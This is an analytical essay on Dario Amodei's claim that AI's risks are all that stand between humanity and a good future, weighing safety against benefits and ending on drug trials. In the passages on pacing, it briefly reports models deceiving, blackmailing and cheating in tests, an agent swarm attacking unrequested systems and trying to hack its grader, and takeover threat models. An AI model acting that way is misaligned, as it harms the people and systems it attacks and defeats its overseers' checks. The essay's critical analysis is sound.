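# Dario Amodei's claim that risks are all that stand between us and a good future with AI

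## What did Amodei claim?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. He has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and previously worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It builds some of the most capable AI systems and also publishes research on how such systems could go wrong. Amodei often talks about those dangers, but in October 2024 he published a long essay on how good life could become if AI goes well. In its first paragraph, he tried to explain how AI's dangers and benefits are related.

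In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks is that "they're the only thing standing between ..." and what he sees as "a fundamentally positive future". Because he and his company spend so much time on risk, people sometimes take him for a pessimist or "doomer" who expects AI to be mostly bad or dangerous, which he denies ("I don't think that at all"). He thinks most people underestimate both how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be.

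The sentence is therefore first an explanation of why an optimist would talk so much about danger, and only second a theory of the future. In an interview that Fortune (2025) reported the following August, Amodei said he still gets "very angry" when people use the "doomer" label, and he traced his hurry to see AI's benefits to the death of his father. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added that a cure for his father's disease arrived only a few years too late. He wrote that essay to ask AI companies to slow down, so he evidently sees no contradiction between badly wanting the benefits and wanting more caution.

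Amodei gives four reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before. The main one, which we can call the leverage argument, is that markets will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while deliberate effort can still change the risks. The other three are about how the head of an AI company sounds when he praises AI. He can come across as a propagandist or as someone trying to distract from the downsides, and Amodei thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own product. He can also sound grandiose. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Finally, he thinks science-fiction topics such as uploaded minds and space exploration make the subject feel unreal to most people and introduce unstated assumptions about what sort of future is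 desirable. The last three reasons don't depend on risks being the only obstacle to a good future. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

### Powerful AI, and a world where everything goes right

The essay is about the effects of what Amodei calls powerful AI. He prefers this term to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of hype. Amodei has in mind a model that probably resembles today's large language models in form and has the following properties:

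- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
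- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and he set the question of timing aside. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks, repeats the definition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he still placed powerful AI in the future. He thought it was likely to arrive if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers add computing power, held for another year or two.

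The definition covers the system's abilities but not its goals. An AI system might have goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not want, a problem known as misalignment, and a misaligned country of geniuses would behave very differently from an aligned one. Amodei addresses this in a parenthesis, where he writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that if we have an unaligned one, "we're back to talking about risks". He thus assumes from the start that developers have solved the alignment problem, or at least solved it well enough.

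Amodei describes the world 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives "if everything goes right". He calls his predictions guesses and expects most of the details to be wrong. He rejects the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time however clever the experimenter is. He finds it equally implausible that extra intelligence would add very little.

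This condition affects how we read Amodei's claim that risks are all that stand between us and a good future. He forecasts what happens if everything goes right, which doesn't show how much of it would happen if we only avoided the disasters. To judge that, we have to look at what he says about each field, and his confidence varies a lot between them.

### How sure he is, field by field

Amodei picks five areas in which AI could most directly improve human life.

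| Field | What could go right | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and physical health | A "compressed 21st century": 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | High; this is his "basic prediction" |
| Neuroscience and mental health | Cures or prevention for most mental illness | High, on the same reasoning, though he calls it a guess |
| Economic development and poverty | New treatments reach poor countries, whose economies catch up quickly | Optimistic about treatments; on growth "hopeful, though not confident", with fast catch-up a "dream scenario" |
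| Peace and governance | Democracies lead the world and become fairer at home | Low; he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to help structurally |
| Work and meaning | People keep a livelihood and a purpose when AI can do nearly everything | Unsettled; he admits "a lack of clear answers" |

Amodei is most confident about discovery and less confident about outcomes that depend on what people do with the discoveries. He argues that more intelligence obviously makes inventing technology much faster or better, whereas economies are full of human constraints.

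The entry on poverty is the most revealing of the five because it shows how the world could avoid disasters, such as losing control of an AI system or the release of a plague, and still fail at something Amodei regards as essential. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort by charities, governments and AI companies. Rapid economic catch-up, he says, is "not what happens by default". He would call it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world while doing little for everyone else.

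He is not perfectly consistent here. At the start of the next part of the essay, he contrasts democracy with health and poverty, which he expects AI to improve "structurally". Perhaps he means that absolute poverty would fall more or less by itself and only the catching-up needs deliberate effort, but he does not say so.

Amodei is clearer that democracy would not follow automatically once the dangers of AI had passed. He argues that AI can help both sides of a human conflict, and that some structural factors even favour autocrats, since AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much better. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people will have to fight for it. He offers a strategy that might improve democracies' odds, and he thinks AI could come to favour democracy everywhere if the strategy worked.

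Amodei writes least about work and meaning. He says he is not necessarily more pessimistic about this area than about the others, but finds it fuzzier and harder to predict. He worries less about meaning than about livelihood, because most people already enjoy plenty of things that they are not the best at and that earn no money. In the long run, though, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. He says a universal basic income could be part of a replacement, mentions some stranger ideas, and warns that exploitative or dystopian arrangements are also possible.

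### Two assumptions that readers run together

The claim that risks are all that stand between us and a good future with AI can be understood in two ways. It could mean that we are unlikely to suffer a catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control, mass killing with AI's help, or a permanent AI-backed dictatorship. Or it could mean that if we avoid catastrophe, most of AI's benefits will follow without special effort. This second idea is the optimistic default.

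The two are independent, and a line of arithmetic shows how they combine. If a catastrophe rules out a good future, then

P(good future) = P(no catastrophe) × P(good future, given no catastrophe).

The first idea is about the first factor on the right, and the optimistic default is about the second. Someone who thought catastrophe 90% likely could still accept the default completely and agree with every word of Amodei's sentence. Another person might think catastrophe very unlikely but still expect AI to leave most of the world poor and badly governed.

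Amodei's sentence concerns only the second factor. The essay puts no number on the chance of catastrophe, but he has given numbers elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reports that in July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. At a public event in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited the 25% alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because things can go really badly without everyone dying.

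A person can be enthusiastic about a good outcome and alarmed by a bad one at the same time. The writer of TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* overlooked this and concluded that Amodei must find disaster unlikely enough to be unconcerned about it. His later statements are hard to square with a lack of concern. In September 2026, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* quoted his view that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

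Amodei's 2025 figures imply the optimistic default in its purest form, though probably by accident. The 25% chance of disaster and 75% chance of a very good future add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is merely disappointing. The second factor in the formula is therefore exactly 1, meaning that every future without a disaster is a very good one. If only half of those futures were good, the overall chance would fall from 75% to about 38%. But the figures are round numbers that he gave on stage in reply to a question about something else, so they shouldn't be relied on much.

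Read literally, the essay's opening sentence implies that removing the risks is enough for a good future, because they are the only thing in the way. Some other passages suggest the same. In the leverage argument, Amodei says that many of the benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything". Near the end, he finds something "overdetermined" about the good world he has described. He thinks intuitions about fairness and cooperation are hard to argue with and build on each other, so humanity was already heading towards the rule of law and democracy, at least "as a statistical tendency". On this view, AI would only get it there sooner.

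Other passages in the same essay count against a literal reading. Amodei writes that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable. In his closing section, he says that he does not know whether his good world is realistic, and that it would take a huge amount of effort and struggle in any case. He also says that everyone, including AI companies, will have to do their part "both to prevent risks and to fully realize the benefits", whereas the opening sentence mentioned only the risks.

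If "risks" means catastrophes, the literal sentence makes a substantial claim, but Amodei's own remarks on poverty, democracy and work contradict it. The word can also be read more broadly. His January 2026 essay sorts the risks into five groups: AI systems with dangerous goals, mass destruction, seizures of power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. On this reading, mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth are risks too. But then anything that might keep a good future from us counts as a risk, which makes the sentence true by definition and almost uninformative.

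A more promising way to defend the claim is to read "fundamentally positive" as a lower bar than "everything goes right". A world that had beaten most diseases but kept most of its old injustices might be fundamentally positive even though not everything had gone right. This reading fits Amodei's wording quite well, though he never draws the distinction.

On balance, the text supports a qualified reading of the claim. Amodei treats avoiding catastrophe as necessary in all five fields and nearly sufficient for scientific and medical discovery, but he asks for deliberate work in the others. This fits his January 2026 description of the 2024 essay's dream as a civilisation that had addressed the risks and also applied powerful AI "with skill and compassion" to raise everyone's quality of life. By June 2026 he thought even medicine needed some help, because he worried that drug regulators built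 for a slower age would hold back the benefits while the risks kept growing.

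## Why would the claim make safety the central task?

If risks are the only thing between us and a good future, working on them can look like the obvious priority. It doesn't follow quite so directly. Bad weather may be the only thing between a farmer and a good harvest, but he has no reason to work on the weather, because he can't change it. Amodei has to show that effort spent on AI's risks achieves more than the same effort spent elsewhere, and the leverage argument is his attempt to do so. Written out in steps, with the parts he leaves implicit filled in, it runs:

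1. Market forces will bring about AI's basic development and many of its benefits, unless a catastrophe intervenes.
2. The risks are not predetermined, and what people do can greatly change how likely they are.
3. A catastrophe would wipe out most of the benefits. (Implicit.)
4. People should put their effort where it changes the outcome most. (Implicit.)
5. So people who want AI's benefits should put their effort into reducing its risks.

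Amodei drew a narrower conclusion in 2024. He was explaining why he and Anthropic talk more about risks than benefits, and he did not say that biologists should switch to AI safety. But a company that puts safety at the centre of its mission needs something like the broader conclusion that safety is the central task.

Amodei trusts market forces to deliver the benefits of AI, but some of those forces can also make a catastrophe more likely. In September 2026 he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute.

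### What the arithmetic supports

Let p be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and let V be the value of the future that follows if we do. If we count a catastrophe as worth nothing, the expected value of the future is

EV = p × V.

Work that raises p by a small amount Δp and V by a small amount ΔV then adds roughly

V·Δp + p·ΔV.

(The full expansion also includes a term Δp·ΔV, which is small enough to ignore.) Suppose that p is 0.75, in line with Amodei's 25% estimate of disaster at the Axios event, and that V is 100, chosen for convenience. The expected value is then 75. Raising p by one percentage point increases it to 76, a gain of 1. Making the future 1% better instead increases it to 75.75, a gain of 0.75, so safety comes out slightly ahead.

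People often defend work on AI risk by pointing out how enormous the future could be. The size of V matters when we compare AI with an unrelated cause, but it doesn't affect whether making a good future likelier is better than improving that future. If V were a million, the two gains would be 10,000 and 7,500, and safety would have the same proportional lead as before.

Two other things do favour safety. One is pessimism, because an extra point of p is worth 1/p times as much as a 1% improvement in V. Someone who thought we had only a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe would value the extra point ten times as highly. The other is that a catastrophe might be worse than nothing, as a permanent dictatorship might be. If we score it at −50 instead of zero, an extra point of p is worth 1.5 instead of 1.

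The case for putting safety first depends mostly on the market premise, though. Suppose a team could spend a year either raising p by a tenth of a percentage point or making the future a tenth of a percent better. The gains are 0.1 and 0.075. If companies would have made nine tenths of that improvement anyway, the team's contribution from improving the future falls to 0.0075, and safety work gains about thirteen times as much. The advantage shrinks back where markets would not have made the improvement, as with treatments for people too poor to pay. Amodei treats V as something people can change when he calls for faster drug approval in his June 2026 essay, and some philosophers argue that improving the future matters more than securing it.

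### From reducing risks to building AI

Someone could accept the whole leverage argument and still work for a regulator or campaign to shut Anthropic down. Anthropic therefore needs further reasons to build a technology it considers dangerous.

Anthropic gave its reasons for building frontier AI in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), published about two years after its founding. It argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study it. Some safety methods also need them. For example, a model can criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles only if it is good enough to apply them. Training these models is expensive, and selling access to them pays for it. Anthropic also admitted that it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe. It considered the possibility that nobody can reliably control systems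 much more capable than people. In that case, developers must not build such systems, and Anthropic's own job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how they should behave and why. The document calls the company's strategy a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the field to others. It says revenue also gives it influence over policy and over what other companies do, but that it must be willing to give up commercial success when its mission requires it. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

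Amodei described the same strategy in September 2026 as a "middle way". In his view, not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He hoped a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety too.

A safety-minded company's research and example raise p in the formula, but its products lower p by giving rivals a reason to hurry. If Anthropic's research added two percentage points and the extra competition subtracted three, the company would be making catastrophe more likely, however sincere its staff were. No one has measured either effect. The leverage argument is a reason to raise p, but it doesn't establish whether building frontier AI raises it.

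### Stopping, slowing and the odds

Amodei's answer depends heavily on the claim that AI is coming anyway. In January 2026 he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because AI has such economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thought only a "slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could gain a lead of a few years by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

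Amodei was fairly hopeful, writing that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He rejected the view that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but considered it a real risk. Models had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests, and he thought a country of AI geniuses that decided to take over the world would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. His optimism is therefore conditional, and it is compatible with a 25% chance of disaster, which is far more risk than most people would accept on a flight.

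Eight months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and he gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

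His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law hinders this. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, to the extent that they could verify them.

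Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, so he has not strictly contradicted himself, but he has moved a long way from the "slight moderation" of January. He also explains why he was unsympathetic to the 2023 proposal to pause AI. The models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show the relevant behaviour, so he thinks extra time is more useful now. If he is right, people can change the pace of AI, which weakens the argument for building it because it is coming anyway.

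### If catastrophe is the likely result

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject Amodei's odds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligent AI with methods like today's would probably cause human extinction. In their view, developers train such systems but do not design their goals, so the goals will differ from what was intended, and a system far more capable than people would pursue them at our expense.

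Amodei replies to this kind of argument without naming anyone. He describes pessimists as reasoning that gaining power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power. He thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". He says they also assume that an AI system single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models take on a range of humanlike characters from their training text.

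Several of the people Amodei had in mind say he got them wrong. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the number of goals is irrelevant, because an AI system that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. Mowshowitz adds that even an AI system guided by virtues or rules could decide it should become more powerful, and he expects the humanlike quirks to fade as systems improve. He also quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that Amodei reverses the burden of proof, since a company building something that might kill everyone should have to show that it won't.

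Yudkowsky seems to be right about what his argument assumes. Amodei's more general point still holds, because people have often been wrong when they tried to predict from theory how training would turn out. That is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't particularly support an estimate of 25% over one of 60%. People can also have good reason to avoid a disaster without definitive proof of it. Amodei himself accepts a more modest version of the worry, which is that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it becomes an existential danger once the models are capable enough.

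Evidence from Anthropic's own models doesn't settle the dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's claim that its models as of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. If these models were safe because their abilities were limited, we can learn little from their record about how safe more capable models will be.

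Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the leverage argument. Because their p is very low, they should value an extra point of safety even more than Amodei does. But they reject the step from reducing risks to building frontier AI. Amodei's best answer is that other people would build it anyway, though that has been harder to argue since he started asking everyone to slow down.

### The cost of delay

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, think caution also harms people. If AI will cure diseases, then in each year of delay people will die whom it could have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that when AI is withheld, the deaths it could have prevented are a form of murder.

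Amodei has personal reasons to take the thought seriously. His father died in 2006, and Fortune reports that the cure rate for his illness rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Amodei also writes that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die if medicine stays as it is. On many of his assumptions, existing people should accept quite a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence sooner.

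About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI medicine could have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would lead to at most 60 million deaths, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would lead to 8 billion. By this rough calculation, a one-year delay is expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than three quarters of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could reduce the risk greatly, which would be far more than enough. A pause might not reduce the risk enough if researchers wasted it or if only the most careful company observed it.

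The sum gives an old person's death the same weight as a child's and ignores everyone not yet born. Including future generations strongly favours caution. Bostrom himself had estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom's later paper also conflicts less with Amodei's view than its premise suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach advanced capabilities quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This resembles Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. Both think time for safety work is most valuable late in development, when researchers can study the dangerous systems directly, though it is hard to know when that stage is near.

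### A race that suits Anthropic's business

It is convenient for the head of an AI company to conclude that careful people ought to build AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to regulate. He agrees with much of what Amodei says about commercial incentives, which is why he doubts that the industry should police itself.

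The argument can be good even if it is convenient, but every company can use it. Each can tell itself that its rivals are more reckless and that it must stay ahead of them. If they all do this, they create the race they all say they regret. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put safety first, and OpenAI gained a formidable competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On the public television station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained that Coxon was not singling out Anthropic. He had concluded that competition prevents any private company from developing AI safely, and that governments must step in. In an open letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop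 the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because no company or country can easily slow down alone.

Anthropic has changed its own promises as the race has gone on. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei had offered a partial defence a month earlier, writing that the policy had repeatedly turned out too rigid, with lines that seemed important in advance and looked silly afterwards. Critics took the change as a retreat. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026),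 they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, also reported complaints that the company had gone back on its promises about regulation.

By then safety was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) describes an event for them where Amodei told the head of JPMorgan Chase, one of the lead underwriters of the company's listing, "We're very paranoid". The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. That day, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control.

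To explain pacing, he compared AI's help with research to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Anthropic proposes to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. The company would then give up most of the added speed and still go 50% faster than before. Unlike the old commitment to pause, the new promise sets no threshold in advance that would let an outsider tell when Anthropic had broken it.

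Whether the promise holds may depend on who can enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic is legally obliged to balance profit against the public good, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over delaying a model. Each founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, though they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy.

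Outside evaluators are the most concrete answer Amodei has offered, and METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows both their value and their limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had seen extensive private data and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, but it would be a good commercial reason as well as a good safety one, so outside readers cannot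 tell which of the two decided the matter.

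## Would the benefits arrive if catastrophe were avoided?

The leverage argument depends on markets delivering many of AI's benefits. Medicine is the best test of this, because Amodei is more confident about it than about almost anything else and explains his reasoning about it in the most detail. If the benefits don't arrive by default in medicine, they are unlikely to do so for poverty or politics.

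### From more intelligence to a century of medicine

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He thinks we should treat intelligence the same way and ask how much faster or better a task gets done when we apply more of it, which he calls the returns to intelligence. He lists five things that limit them:

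- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and institutions, including the rules for clinical trials.
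- Physical laws are absolute.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

In biology the main obstacles are slow experiments, poor data and complexity. Many biologists conclude that AI can do little more than analyse the data they already have. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, direct robots or people to run them, and invent new methods.

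Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. At ten a year, it would make 50 to 100 discoveries in 5 to 10 years, as many as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

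Amodei gives several reasons why AI could speed up these discoveries tenfold. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. And most discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue many at once. But he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because each discovery still needs some experiments that nobody can speed up.

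These are reasonable grounds for expecting a speed-up, though we can't infer its size from them. Researchers who succeed once also get better laboratories and more funding, which helps them succeed again, and missed opportunities are much easier to see afterwards. Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A contributor to the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident the bottlenecks can't be bypassed, given how much intellectual labour AI would supply.

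Amodei ends his argument by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries. This step is the easiest to challenge, because researchers have to test a discovery on people before it can become a treatment.

### A better drug is not always a faster trial

Amodei accepts that clinical trials are slow. He blames bureaucracy for part of the delay, but thinks much of it arises because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Drugs with large effects get through trials faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If an excellent drug takes about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts at a disease within his 5-to-10-year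 timeframe.

Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and she agrees that AI could raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see the drug's effects.

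Teslo quotes Amodei as saying that trials will take one year. But in the transcript of the interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes that they will take a year, and Amodei says only that they will go much faster "but not infinitely fast". Teslo's criticism still applies to Amodei's 2024 essay, which gives about a year per drug.

A little statistics shows where each of them is right. The number of patients that a simple trial needs in each group is roughly

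n ≈ 21 × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ measures how much patients vary for other reasons. (The 21 comes from the usual standards: a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.) If the drug works twice as well, δ doubles and δ² quadruples, so the trial needs about a quarter as many patients. A trial of 12,000 people could shrink to 3,000. This is Amodei's point, and it is correct.

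But the formula doesn't include time. If a treatment is meant to prevent dementia twenty years later, researchers have to wait to see who develops it, however well the treatment works, unless they can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts dementia. This problem is most severe for treatments meant to slow ageing.

Fractures and infections are somewhat different, because they accumulate throughout a trial. Fewer of them are needed to show that a better drug works, so its makers could keep the trial large and finish early. The COVID vaccines benefited from this. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people during the pandemic and soon recorded 170 infections, only 8 of them among the vaccinated. The vaccine was excellent, but the disease was also common and quick to appear, which is true of few of the diseases on Amodei's list.

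### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. As a result, 83.7% of final-stage trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But this good chance of success has not been enough to make companies rush to develop osteoporosis drugs.

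Instead, Teslo counts only two candidates left in late-stage development. Even that count is too high, because *Proxy Praxis*, her longer case study for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, places one of them in Phase II, the middle stage of testing. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a final-stage trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Most companies can't afford that, or can find a quicker use for the money.

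Teslo expects AI to make this imbalance worse. If AI produces good drug candidates for every disease while trials stay slow, investors will prefer the diseases where results come quickly. She cites a 2015 study by Eric Budish and colleagues, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. For blood cancers, regulators usually accept early signs of success, such as a response to treatment, in place of survival. For solid tumours, they accept such signs in only about half of approvals.

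Osteoporosis also has an early sign, bone density. In December 2025 the FDA (2025), the American drug regulator, agreed that companies could test drugs by the change in hip bone density after 24 months instead of by counting fractures. IFP had estimated that such a trial would need only 500 to 1,000 patients, cost less than $100 million and last under 18 months, though the FDA's 24-month measure makes that last estimate too optimistic. The trials still take a long time, but far more companies can afford them.

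A small group of academics spent twelve years winning this change. Doctors had measured bone density for decades, and the group needed no new discoveries or experiments. They spent years finding and negotiating for data that companies already held on more than 150,000 people in 50 trials, then years more dealing with the FDA. Drug companies supplied most of the project's total funding of about $2 million but gave the work low priority, because any rival could use the result for free.

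This counts against the idea that markets will deliver the benefits. More than 10 million Americans have osteoporosis, and the project was expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars on each trial, yet it received little commercial funding. A country of geniuses might have analysed the data in an afternoon, but would still have needed the companies' permission to access it.

Early signs can also mislead. Fluoride made bones denser but failed to prevent fractures, because the new bone was brittle. Small trials can also miss dangers that large ones would catch. The drug company Merck tested odanacatib on more than 16,000 women in a 12-year programme. The drug met its targets for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it because a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 women might have missed that risk, and a stronger effect on bone would not have revealed it any sooner.

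### The drug pipeline in June 2026

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he was worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could process them. But when the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that AI's benefits were fragile by default, Amodei mostly disagreed, at least for rich countries. He said that when something is clearly better than the alternatives and there is a lot of money to be made on it, "it's actually hard for the regulatory system to stop it".

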